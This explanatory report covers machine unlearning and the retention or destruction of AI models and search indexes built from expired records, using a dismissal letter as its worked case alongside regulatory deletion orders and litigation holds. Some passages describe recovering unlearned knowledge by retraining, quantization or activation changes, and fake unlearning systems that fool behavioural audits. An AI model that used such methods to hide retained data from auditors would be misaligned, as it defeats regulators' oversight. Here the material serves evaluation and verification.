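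A third method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. For the forget set, RMU pushes the activations in some layers towards a random direction, so that later layers receive no useful information. For the retain set, it keeps the activations close to their original values. *SoK* (2025), a review of these methods, classifies gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt to control behaviour.

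RMU can also damage related abilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make a small model lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. After RMU, the model still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, but only 62 per cent of the addition and subtraction problems. Training the model to treat all answers to multiplication and division problems as equally likely worked better, with scores of 1.3 and 80 per cent. Avoiding this damage is harder in a drafting model, because dismissal letters resemble each other far more closely than division resembles addition.

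### Recovering information after unlearning

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information or may only have stopped producing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish the two. They applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the remaining facts cannot be inferred from the others, any improvement on them had to come from information still in the weights.

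The unlearning methods gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers mostly hid, rather than removed, facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. When each method was applied in a way that left the model's other abilities largely intact, retraining restored accuracy on those facts to at least 88 per cent of the original model's.

The result was different for facts learned in fine-tuning, and this result matters more for the company. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people, then applied unlearning. With gradient difference and with training on wrong answers, accuracy after the retraining attack was less than 35 per cent of the original. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that had never learned the birth years reached 31 per cent after the same retraining, so the attack probably recovered little or nothing. With RMU, the attack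 recovered most of the information.

A company should not rely too heavily on the good result, which comes from a single set of invented facts. Deeb and Roger also warn that the test can miss facts that a method has hidden separately in different parts of the model, but it can detect some deliberate hiding. In one experiment, they trained birth years into half of a model's layers and applied unlearning only to the other half, so the information had to still be there. Accuracy on those facts fell to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent.

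Knowledge removed from a model can return without an attack. Organisations often compress a model by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO with added protection for other text. On average, the unlearned models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, which allows only 16 values, the figure was 83 per cent. In one test on the Harry Potter books, it rose from 13 to 89 per cent.

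Rounding has this effect because unlearning changes the weights very little. To avoid damaging the model, one widely used benchmark uses a learning rate thirty times lower than the one Meta used for Llama 3 8B. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34 and the compressed model stores weights in steps of 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the change is lost. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that changes smaller than half a step are likely to disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that larger changes to selected parts of the model made unlearning survive rounding better, but the results were unstable. If the company uses approximate unlearning, it has to test every compressed version as well as the full model.

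Another attack did not change the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how Łucki and colleagues altered the internal calculations of a running model that had been made to unlearn hazardous biology. Its score on a biology test rose to 64.7 per cent, slightly above the 64.4 per cent it scored before unlearning.

### More durable methods

Lee and colleagues showed that a model can keep something useful from its training data even when its outputs do not reveal it. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they afterwards trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster.

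A new model with random starting weights, trained on the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Lee and colleagues therefore propose unlearning first, then training another model on the unlearned model's outputs, a method called distillation. This other model can be new, or a copy of the old one with its weights partly replaced with noise. More noise made the unlearning more durable but required more training. At the strongest setting, the noisy copy resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 per cent as much computing.

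Those results come from small models that were made to forget a whole language or a type of arithmetic. On the more realistic task of removing hazardous knowledge from Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 per cent, and some other methods struck a similar balance between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping the rest. Lee and colleagues think this was because they used too little training text. A supplier that already plans to distil its model could add unlearning with little extra computing. The company has less to gain, since retraining its adapter takes little computing and gives an exact result.

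Newer benchmarks are starting to use tougher tests, but many results still come from easier ones. TOFU fine-tunes models on facts about invented authors, then tests whether the facts about some of them can be removed. Its data is the closest match to a personnel file. MUSE checks for verbatim text, knowledge and signs that the deleted data was used in training. *PrivUn* (2026) objects that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP (a test of hazardous knowledge) consider only people who read a model's outputs, not attackers who retrain it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test to compare recent methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

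Other benchmarks test whether a model can deduce a deleted fact from the information it retains. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes an earlier one, Eval-DU, and itself tests reasoning that takes several steps. A model might forget the dismissal letter but retain the minutes of the employee's appeal, which make the reason for his dismissal obvious. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports warnings that apparent progress can depend heavily on how researchers build a benchmark and what they measure, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence that a model has forgotten a particular letter.

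### Removing data, removing knowledge and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 specialists in computing, law and policy, argue that people use "unlearning" for goals that need different methods. Retraining removes specific documents from the training data. It does not necessarily remove what the model can infer from the remaining documents, and neither kind of removal guarantees that the model will never produce the information. For the dismissal letter, the goals look like this:

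| Goal | What the company would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data | Retrain without the letter | The model learns the reasons from the appeal minutes |
| Remove the knowledge | Retrain without any document that reveals the reasons | The company misses a document, or removes so much that the model drafts badly |
| Prevent the output | Block answers about the dismissal | The information stays in the weights, and someone finds a way around the block |

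Bogen and colleagues give the example of an image model whose training data included no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey because people had shared their own photographs from Disney parks. They also describe a model that reveals someone's health problem without having trained on that person's data. A user supplies a few facts about the person, and the model infers the problem from what it learned about similar people. Similarly, a manager who mentions a night supervisor's poor attendance record could get the right reason for the supervisor's dismissal.

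This argument is correct, but not every deletion duty covers all of these goals. If a retention schedule requires the company to destroy the letter, a lucky guess by a model that never trained on it does not mean the company kept a copy. Bogen and colleagues similarly point out that removing the data may satisfy people who object that a company used it without their consent, even if the model can still make inferences about them. The dismissed employee, by contrast, might care much more about what managers can find out.

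A company could also reply that the law requires only reasonable steps. Bogen and colleagues largely accept this. Some privacy laws allow for "disproportionate effort", and they recommend that judges and regulators decide what counts as reasonable best efforts for each goal. They would not expect a company that removed the required data and suppressed related outputs to face a massive fine just because its model could still approximate the information.

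The reply has limits. Bourtoule and colleagues describe the GDPR's right to erasure as a duty to take "reasonable steps", but in Article 17 those words concern telling other organisations about an erasure request after the data has become public. The separate duty to erase has exceptions but does not use that phrase. A rule that requires destruction beyond reconstruction is even stricter.

Whether an effort is reasonable also depends on the alternatives. A supplier that would have to repeat pretraining a huge model to remove one letter has a good case for doing less. The company can retrain its adapter for a tiny fraction of that cost, so it would struggle to justify gradient ascent as its best effort.

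### Suppression and released weights

Suppression blocks an output without changing the weights. A filter might check each answer for the employee's name, or the model might be instructed to refuse questions about former staff. This is cheap and quick, and it protects the employee from the most likely harm, which is an ordinary manager seeing the information in an answer.

Suppression also has some support in European law. In 2019 the CJEU ruled that when Google has to remove links from the results of searches for a person's name, it must do so on its versions for EU member states. Where necessary, it must also seriously discourage users there from reaching the links in other ways. As Bogen and colleagues note, the ruling did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. The comparison with the company is weak, though, because Google was listing pages that other people had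 published, whereas the company wrote the letter, trained the model on it and controls both.

To filter out answers that name the dismissed employee, the company has to keep his name on a list, perhaps with the reason for his dismissal, after it has destroyed the letter. It also has to protect that list and set a date for destroying it. A filter that looks for exact phrases will miss a reworded answer, and one that blocks every mention of absence will interfere with ordinary letters.

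The filter works only when people use the model through the company's system. If the company publishes the weights or gives them to a contractor, the recipient can run the model without the filter. Bogen and colleagues point out that open-weight models cannot enforce such controls by themselves, so everyone who uses one would have to add their own. Approximate unlearning remains in effect when the weights are shared, but a recipient may be able to recover the information by retraining or compressing them.

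Nobody can reliably recall weights after releasing them. An adapter with 20 million weights takes up about 40 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so an employee could copy it to a phone in seconds. A company can publish a retrained version and ask recipients to delete the old one. A contract may give the company a right to insist on deletion, but the company cannot find copies it does not know about. It therefore needs to remove sensitive records before training any model it intends to release.

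### What a regulator could verify

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to check unlearning, distinguishes tests of a model's behaviour from tests of its internal parameters. Behavioural tests are easier because a regulator only has to ask the model questions, but a dishonest company can prepare the answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) built fake unlearning systems that changed image classifiers' final answers but not their internal representations of the images. These systems passed behavioural tests about 97 per cent of the time.

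Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's internal representations before and after the supposed unlearning. This comparison was right in about 95 to 99 per cent of cases and rejected more than 99 per cent of the fakes. It may not work as well on language models. It also requires the original model and the deleted data, so the company would have to keep the old adapter and the letter until the regulator had finished.

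Sarmasarkar and colleagues test the unlearning method instead of one finished model. Some approximate methods come with a mathematical guarantee, with the same formula as differential privacy, that uses a number ε to limit how much the result can differ from a model retrained without the data. The auditor runs training and unlearning many times, each time choosing at random which batches of data to include and then delete. The auditor then tries to guess those batches from each finished model. If the guesses are better than chance, the auditor can calculate a minimum value for ε.

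Methods with a guarantee passed this audit, with very low minimums. For methods without one, including gradient ascent, the minimum was often above 50 or 60. A limit of 50 would allow a result to become about 5 × 10²¹ times more likely, which is no protection. The experiments used images and Shakespeare's text. This kind of audit can disprove a claim of unlearning but cannot prove one, because a better guessing method might still succeed. It also does not show whether a company ran the method on a particular letter.

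No one can confirm exact unlearning from the weights alone. Bourtoule and colleagues note that training on different datasets can produce the same weights, so proof has to come from how the company trained the model. But *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) warns that existing schemes that use logs, random seeds or hashes to document training are easy to spoof and hard to use at scale.

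For a small adapter, a regulator could go further and repeat the training. It would check that the new dataset does not contain the letter or its near-copies, then train from the supplier's weights, following the company's log. The company has to plan ahead to make the training repeatable, because running calculations in parallel can make the results vary slightly. If the training is repeatable, the regulator's adapter should have the same hash as the company's, which would be strong evidence that the company trained its adapter without the letter. A matching hash would not show that the company had deleted every copy of the old adapter, and a regulator could hardly repeat the pretraining of a large model.

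## What have deletion orders and preservation duties required in practice?

Regulators in the United States and South Korea have ordered companies to destroy whole models, which avoids having to check whether a single record was removed. In each case, the regulator had accused someone of mishandling data. A company whose records have simply reached the end of their retention period is in a different position, and it may also have a legal duty to keep the model as evidence.

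### Five orders to destroy models

Four of the five orders below came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. They concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy; Everalbum, which ran the photo-storage app Ever and sold face-recognition software; Kurbo, a WW (formerly Weight Watchers) weight-loss app for children and families; and Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) issued the fifth, against the payment company Alipay.

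| Order | What the authority said was wrong | What had to go | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | It took Facebook users' data after falsely promising not to collect names or other identifying details | The data and any work product from it, including algorithms | 10 days after the order took effect |
| Everalbum, 2021 | It misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those people's photos and videos, face embeddings made without consent, and models developed with users' images | 30 days for photos and videos, 90 days for the rest |
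| WW/Kurbo, 2022 | It collected children's data without proper parental notice and consent, and kept it indefinitely | The data, and models developed with it | 30 days for data, 90 days for models |
| Rite Aid, 2024 | It used face recognition without proper safeguards and wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters | Photos and videos, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | 45 days |
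| Alipay, 2025 | It built a scoring model from data that another company had sent without users' consent | The model | None announced |

All four US orders cover models made even partly from the data. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum applies to any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users. On a literal reading, one user's photograph would be enough to bring a model under the order, even if nobody could recover the photograph from the model. Unlearning the photograph would not exempt the model, because the company would still have used the photograph to develop it.

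The Everalbum order also applies to face embeddings, which it defines as data "such as a numeric vector" derived from an image of a face. Everalbum could keep an embedding if the user gave express consent within the 90 days. It could not keep its models on that basis, probably because one person's consent could not cover the other people whose photographs were used to develop them.

### Checking that the model is gone

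The US orders rely mainly on the company's written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it has destroyed everything on the list. In Everalbum's case, the FTC could also demand records, interview staff and have investigators pose as customers. The FTC might catch a company that kept selling the banned software this way, but it would be less likely to find a copy of the weights on a forgotten disk.

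Cambridge Analytica was especially unlikely to provide a sworn statement. It filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC's *Final Order* also required the company to name everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Rite Aid went further in dealing with copies. It gave the company 60 days to identify every outside recipient of the images or models, except government bodies. Rite Aid had to tell the recipients to delete the material, demand written confirmation and send their replies to the FTC, but it did not have to inspect their computers.

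Alipay's model predicted whether a customer would have enough money to pay for purchases in Apple's App Store. To help build it, the Korean company Kakao Pay sent Alipay its users' account balances, recent payments and other details in 2018. From June 2019 to May 2024, Kakao Pay sent data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people, many of whom did not use Apple devices. The PIPC (2025) said it ordered Alipay to destroy the model to address the "root cause of violations", but its announcement did not explain how it would check that Alipay had done so.

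Kakao Pay challenged its own penalty of about 6 billion won and lost in the Seoul Administrative Court in June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports the court's holding that users who had agreed to identity checks and billing had not agreed to the scoring. The case did not test the order against Alipay. The US orders have had little testing either, because Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case and the other three companies settled.

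### A deletion without an order against the developer

In March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. OkCupid had allegedly violated its privacy policy by giving users' photographs to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), OkCupid's founders had allegedly invested in Clarifai, which paid nothing for the data and had no agreement governing its use.

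The settlement bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. Clarifai was not a party, and the FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing. Even so, Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted about three million photographs, and it has confirmed that it also deleted the models trained on them (The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026)). It received the photographs in 2014. Twelve years is enough time for a developer to copy a model, sell it or use it to train others, so a late deletion may leave copies and derived models in place.

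### The proceeds of a wrong

The authorities behind these orders treated the models as proceeds of wrongdoing. In a statement published with the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He called this a course correction, because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data. In the Kurbo case, the FTC chair similarly spoke of "ill-gotten data" and algorithms derived from it.

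These orders apply whether or not anyone can extract a photograph or a bank balance from the model, just as a court can make a fraudster give up a car bought with the victim's money even though the car doesn't contain the money. The copyright and privacy rulings discussed earlier mostly do depend on extraction, because they concern what the model contains.

The Rite Aid case fits the idea of proceeds less well, because the FTC's complaint about face recognition concerned the harm Rite Aid did with the system more than how it obtained the pictures. Destroying the models was partly a way to take a harmful tool out of use. That reason also depends on the company's misconduct, not on the age of its data.

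The distinction matters for the dismissal letter because the company wrote it and had good reason to keep it for seven years. If the company also had the right to fine-tune its drafting model on the letter, the adapter did not come from unlawful conduct, even once the letter is due for destruction. The company then has to destroy the adapter only if a rule covers what the adapter still contains, or if the company has promised to destroy it.

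Two FTC orders name models in their provisions on past misconduct but not in their schedules for routine data deletion. The Kurbo order required a retention schedule that would delete children's personal information no later than a year after a user last tracked food, weight or activity (Wiley Rein, *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information*, 2022). The Rite Aid order limited the retention of biometric information to five years, with exceptions for legal duties and fresh consent.

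That silence is useful evidence, but it does not exempt every model. A model that could output a child's name and weight might contain personal information, so the schedule would arguably apply to it. The parties also negotiated these terms to settle particular disputes, not to set a general rule for expired data.

Keeping data too long can also be a violation in itself. Everalbum told users that it would delete their photographs when they closed their accounts, then stored them indefinitely. WW and Kurbo allegedly broke a rule against keeping children's data longer than necessary. If the company promised its staff that nothing derived from their personnel files would outlast the retention period, it could face a similar complaint for keeping the adapter. Its position would be worse if it had never had a legal basis for training on the files.

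### What European authorities can order

European data-protection authorities can also order a company to erase a model, but the EDPB expects them to consider narrower measures first. When a company has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If partial erasure is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both.

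Any such order has to be proportionate. The authority can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It can also consider that the company could fix the problem by retraining, which would take little compute for a small adapter. An authority can order erasure on its own initiative, so the night supervisor would not have to ask for it.

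The EDPB's opinion considers what happens when the unlawfully trained model stays in use:

- If the same company uses a model that still contains personal data, the authority decides case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. When the company relies on its "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, the breach counts against it in the balance with people's rights.
- If another company uses such a model, it should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found a breach. The checks should be more thorough where the risks are greater.
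- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, later use is unaffected, but the authority can still act against the original training.

An anonymous model built from unlawfully used data might therefore stay in use in Europe, while the wording of the FTC's orders would require it to be destroyed. National law can be stricter than the EDPB's general approach. Italy's data-protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules, according to the EDPB's opinion.

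This part of the opinion covers only models trained without a proper legal basis. For a model trained lawfully, the relevant rule is Article 17 of the GDPR, which requires a company to erase personal data it no longer needs for its purposes. Unlike the FTC's orders, Article 17 applies to the adapter only if the adapter contains personal data.

### The Anthropic settlement

In *Bartz v Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In June 2025 the judge held that training on books was fair use, which US copyright law permits, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works.

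The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the files it had downloaded from two collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and the copies made from those files, except for anything it had a legal duty to preserve. It did not require Anthropic to destroy any model or its scans of printed books it had bought.

These terms match the judge's view of what Anthropic did wrong. If the settlement had used the FTC's wording, Anthropic would also have had to destroy any model developed even partly with the pirated files. The authors released claims over Anthropic's past conduct but not over its models' outputs. The settlement therefore does not decide whether any of the models contains a copy of a book, and a private agreement would not bind other courts on that question anyway.

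For a company deleting expired records, the settlement is an example of deleting source files while keeping models. It is not legal authority for keeping a model that has memorized the files, because nobody in the case had to decide whether that was allowed.

### The ChatGPT logs

A court can also forbid deletion. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as possible evidence that it had reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removes a deleted conversation from its systems within 30 days, so some of those logs were being deleted while the cases were pending.

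On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but a district judge upheld the order in June. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers of ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or business customers whose contracts said OpenAI would store no data.

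The parties later agreed to end the general duty, and the court approved the agreement in October. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new conversations as of 26 September, about four and a half months after the order. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved, including conversations that users had deleted while the order was in force, and to keep preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had identified.

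The order covered logs, not weights or embeddings. The closest equivalent to those logs in the company's systems is the log of questions and answers from the personnel search, which may quote the dismissal letter. If the company planned to empty that log when it deleted the index entries, a similar order would require it to keep the log.

### Legal holds on models and indexes

A legal hold needs no court order. In US federal courts, it covers relevant information stored electronically, so there is no obvious reason to exclude weights and vectors. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party loses such information because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be restored or replaced. The judge can impose the harshest penalties only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

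Preserving a search index is harder than preserving a paper file because a working index keeps changing. Staff add documents, the software clears deleted entries and old backups expire. A dated copy is usually more useful than trying to freeze the live index. The company should also keep the embedding model, since a different model would convert questions into vectors that aren't comparable with those in the index.

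An adapter can't run without the supplier's original weights, so the company has to preserve both, along with the instructions and settings that managers used. Even then, the model may write a different letter each time, so the saved draft is better evidence of what a manager saw on a particular day. The lawyers will need to run the model if the dispute is about how it treats different groups of staff.

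The EU's AI Act adds duties to keep documents, mainly for high-risk systems once that part of the act takes effect. Article 18 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after placing it on the market or putting it into service. The minimum for the system's automatic logs is six months. For general-purpose models from outside the EU, the provider's EU representative must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

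A tool that only drafts letters may not be high-risk, but a system intended to help decide whom to dismiss generally would be. Its documentation could easily have to be kept longer than the seven years for the letter. This need not cause a conflict, because the documentation must describe the training data and its origin but need not reproduce every document. Article 18 does not list the weights or the training files among the things to keep. The six-month minimum for logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

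### A hold and an erasure request on the same adapter

Suppose another former employee sues the company just before the night supervisor's letter is due for destruction. She alleges that the drafting model wrote harsher letters about older staff. The adapter and its training files are now evidence. That same week, the night supervisor asks the company to erase his data, which may include whatever the adapter has memorized about him.

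The hold takes priority over erasure for as long as the evidence is needed. Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data from the right to erasure, but only to the extent that a company needs it to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The lawsuit therefore justifies keeping the adapter for the lawyers but not, by itself, letting managers continue to use it.

The company can satisfy most of both duties by keeping the old adapter but taking it out of use. It can move the adapter, its training files and the relevant logs to storage that only the legal team can open, then train a replacement without the letter. It should not use approximate unlearning on the preserved adapter, because that would alter the evidence. If the lawsuit does not concern the search index, the company can delete the letter's entries there as planned. It should also tell the night supervisor what it is keeping and why.

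Removing his letter from the preserved training files is riskier, even if it looks irrelevant to the other employee's claim. Her experts may need the complete set to work out why the model produced that text. Before deleting anything, the company should ask her lawyers or the court to agree to a narrower hold.

The answer is less certain when the lawsuit is foreign. The GDPR has a separate exception for legal obligations, but it covers only those under EU or member-state law, so an American preservation order does not qualify by itself. The company could still rely on the exception for legal claims if it could show why it needed this particular data. A European authority might accept a locked copy of one adapter but object to an indefinite hold on every employee's file.

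Deletion orders usually let companies keep data they have a legal duty to preserve. Cambridge Analytica could keep data for as long as a court order or other legal obligation required, and Everalbum could keep photographs, embeddings and models that were evidence in pending litigation. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and which obligation prevented deletion. Once that obligation ended, it had 30 days to swear that it had deleted the material.

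## Which disposal rule fits weights, and which fits an index?

An organisation that has done nothing wrong and faces no lawsuit still needs a rule for the models and indexes it made from expired records. It has four to choose from:

- **Inheritance:** dispose of the model or index when its source is due for destruction.
- **Independence:** give it a retention period of its own, as for software.
- **Extractability:** treat it as a copy of whatever someone can recover from it with reasonable effort.
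- **Periodic rebuilding:** leave expired records out of the next version and withdraw the old version by a fixed date.

Inheritance suits a search index because the company can apply it to each entry separately. Periodic rebuilding suits fine-tuned weights better, and the company can use an extractability test to determine whether it has to act before the next rebuild.

### Inheritance

A seven-year limit on a letter achieves little if a copy can stay in use for twenty. Archives already apply inheritance to backups, so a backup follows the disposal rule of the records it copies. The disposition schedules of the US Defense Secretary's office include a federal rule that an agency must destroy a backup immediately after deleting the identical temporary records, or when a later backup replaces it. The rule is also simple to apply, because nobody has to test what the copy would reveal.

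The rule fits an index well. The entries repeat the letter's text, so the reason for destroying the letter applies to them too, and the rest of the index still works without them.

None of the archives' schedules or regulators' guidance discussed here applies inheritance to weights when a record expires. The FTC's orders have a similar effect, but only after alleged misconduct. Some civil-society groups want a comparable rule for unlawful training. They told the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that developers must retrain non-compliant models on compliant data, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*.

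When one training document expires, the company would have to destroy the whole adapter. Suppose the company's ten million training tokens come from 20,000 documents of 500 tokens each, with destruction dates spread evenly over seven years. A document would then expire about every three hours, and the company would have to train a new adapter each time.

Under inheritance, the company could train a separate adapter for each expiry year. It would then have about seven adapters at any time, each trained on a seventh of the files, and would have to choose which one to use to draft a manager's letter.

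### Independence

A drafting model does a job that none of its source letters could, and it may be useful evidence long after the letters are gone. Organisations already keep software records on this basis. The University of Washington keeps the documentation of its in-house systems, including source code, for six years after it replaces or stops using them. Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024) bases retention on "the content and function of the record, not its format". The model's function supports giving it a separate retention period, but any content it has memorised from a letter supports applying that letter's period.

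Researchers also have reasons to keep models. Tonkin and Tourte, in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, argue that preserving data and models helps people reproduce experiments, recreate a model and evaluate it on new groups of users. They add that preservation can help with erasure, because a developer who has kept the other training data can retrain without the deleted item.

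Germany's digital-industry association takes the independence position on weights. BVDW (2025) argues that a language model contains no editable personal records that could be erased, so developers should protect people by addressing specific outputs instead. It says there is no real-world evidence of a relevant risk that private information appearing only marginally in training data can be extracted.

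That describes most private letters in a huge pretraining set reasonably well, though the GPT-2 experiment recovered one person's contact details. It is a poor description of a company's own adapter, because an employee's name may appear often enough in his personnel file for a small model to memorize it.

One objection to a separate retention period for the index is that the letter's contents can outlast the letter. But that period can be short. The general US schedule lets agencies keep an ordinary finding aid until they no longer need it, but the Department of Energy (2025) tells its staff to destroy one when it is two years old. Under that limit, the index the company built in the letter's fifth year would be gone by the end of the seventh, but one built in the sixth year could outlast the letter by up to a year. A fixed retention period therefore limits the delay but doesn't guarantee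 that the index is destroyed by the letter's deadline.

Independence works best for things that contain nothing of the letter, such as system documentation and a supplier's model that never trained on it.

### The extractability test

The ICO has adopted a version of this test for erasure requests. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* explains that an organisation erasing someone's training data need not erase the models built on it unless they "contain that data or can be used to infer it". If the models do contain the data, the organisation may have to retrain or delete them. The ICO's test covers more than Lemley and Cooper's functional test for copyright, because it counts inference as well as copying.

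France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, starts from the EDPB's test for anonymity. But its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) allows the developer of a model that fails the test to refuse a request that would be disproportionately difficult to meet.

The test has the advantage of matching the action to the harm. A company can keep an adapter that has learned only the tone of its old letters, but must deal with one that reproduces their text.

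Its weakness is that leakage is hard to prove. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to tell whether a model leaks someone's data unless that person presents evidence. The night supervisor can hardly provide that evidence, since he no longer has access to the company's systems. The CNIL puts more of the work on the developer. It recommends that the developer search the training data for the person, if it still has the data, and then query the model with carefully chosen prompts. A developer that cannot rule out memorization should tell the person so.

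Supporters can reply that a company can test the weights better than an outsider can, because it also holds the letter. But it loses that advantage when it destroys the letter, and the CNIL warns that as techniques improve, developers may later have to grant requests they can now refuse. Keeping the letter for future tests would defeat the purpose of destroying it. The company should therefore treat an unclear result as a positive one.

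The UK position may change. Regulations in force since May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Burges Salmon, 2026). The ICO was still working on the code in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026).

### Periodic rebuilding

The CNIL lets developers retrain periodically, so one training run can handle several requests. A developer normally has a month to answer a request and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous, provided it tells the person. If the next run is later than that, the developer can filter the outputs in the meantime. After retraining, it has to give users the updated model, if necessary under a contract that forbids them to use outdated versions.

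That guidance covers individual requests. None of the regulators or archives discussed here has adopted periodic rebuilding for records that expire under a retention schedule. The National Archives' schedule for records management applies the same idea to emergency copies of essential records, which an agency destroys when the next cycle replaces them.

The drawback is delay. If the company retrains every T months and takes g months to withdraw the old version, a record that expires just after a run can influence the model for another T + g months. The average delay is T/2 + g. The table assumes withdrawal takes one month.

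| Time between runs | Average delay | Longest delay | Longest delay as a share of seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.5 months | 2 months | 2% |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | 4 months | 5% |
| 12 months | 7 months | 13 months | 15% |

The company can avoid this delay because its retention schedule sets the destruction dates in advance. At each run, it can leave out every record that will expire before the new version is due for withdrawal. With runs every three months, that means any record with four months or less left. The drawback is that new runs exclude each record for the last 5 per cent of its retention period.

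Erasure requests arrive without notice, so the delay still applies to them. To meet the CNIL's three-month maximum by retraining alone, a company would have to retrain every two months and withdraw the old version within a month.

Each training run has to start from the supplier's original weights. If the engineers continued training last quarter's adapter, the new one would keep whatever the old one had memorized. They should also leave the old adapter's drafts out of the training set, because a draft may repeat a memorized sentence.

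Rebuilding also destroys old versions that researchers or a tribunal might want. The company can keep the logs and the letters its managers sent, which are usually enough to explain an ordinary letter. If someone is likely to challenge the model itself, a legal hold would preserve the weights.

### The dismissal letter in year seven

The table applies each rule to the search index, the fine-tuned adapter and the supplier's base model, which never trained on the letter.

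| What the company has | Rule | Action | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | Inheritance | Delete the letter's entries and clear them from the disk | A little staff time and a clean-up | Backups, and copies with other identifiers |
| Search index | Independence | Keep the entries until the index reaches its own date | None now | Managers can still read the letter |
| Search index | Extractability | Delete the entries, because the text is readable | The same as inheritance, plus tests if the index holds only vectors | The same as inheritance |
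| Search index | Periodic rebuilding | Leave the letter out of the next rebuild | Embedding every document again | Managers can find the letter until then |
| Adapter | Inheritance | Destroy the adapter and affected checkpoints, then retrain | A training run at every destruction date | Copies that nobody recorded |
| Adapter | Independence | Keep it until it reaches its own date | None now | It may disclose the name or reasons for years |
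| Adapter | Extractability | Test it, and destroy it if the letter is recoverable or the result is unclear | An engineer's time, perhaps a training run | Reworded disclosures and better attacks later |
| Adapter | Periodic rebuilding | Train the next version without the letter and withdraw the old one | One run for all the records that expire in the period | A delay if the company did not plan ahead, and unrecorded copies |
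| Base model | All four | None | Checking the supplier's contract | Copies of the letter in the supplier's logs |

The base model needs no action under any rule, because the letter is not one of its sources. But if the supplier hosts the model, every search that retrieves the letter sends its text to the supplier in a prompt. The supplier may log those prompts, and if it also trains on them, the letter may become one of its next model's sources. The company needs a contract that prevents this.

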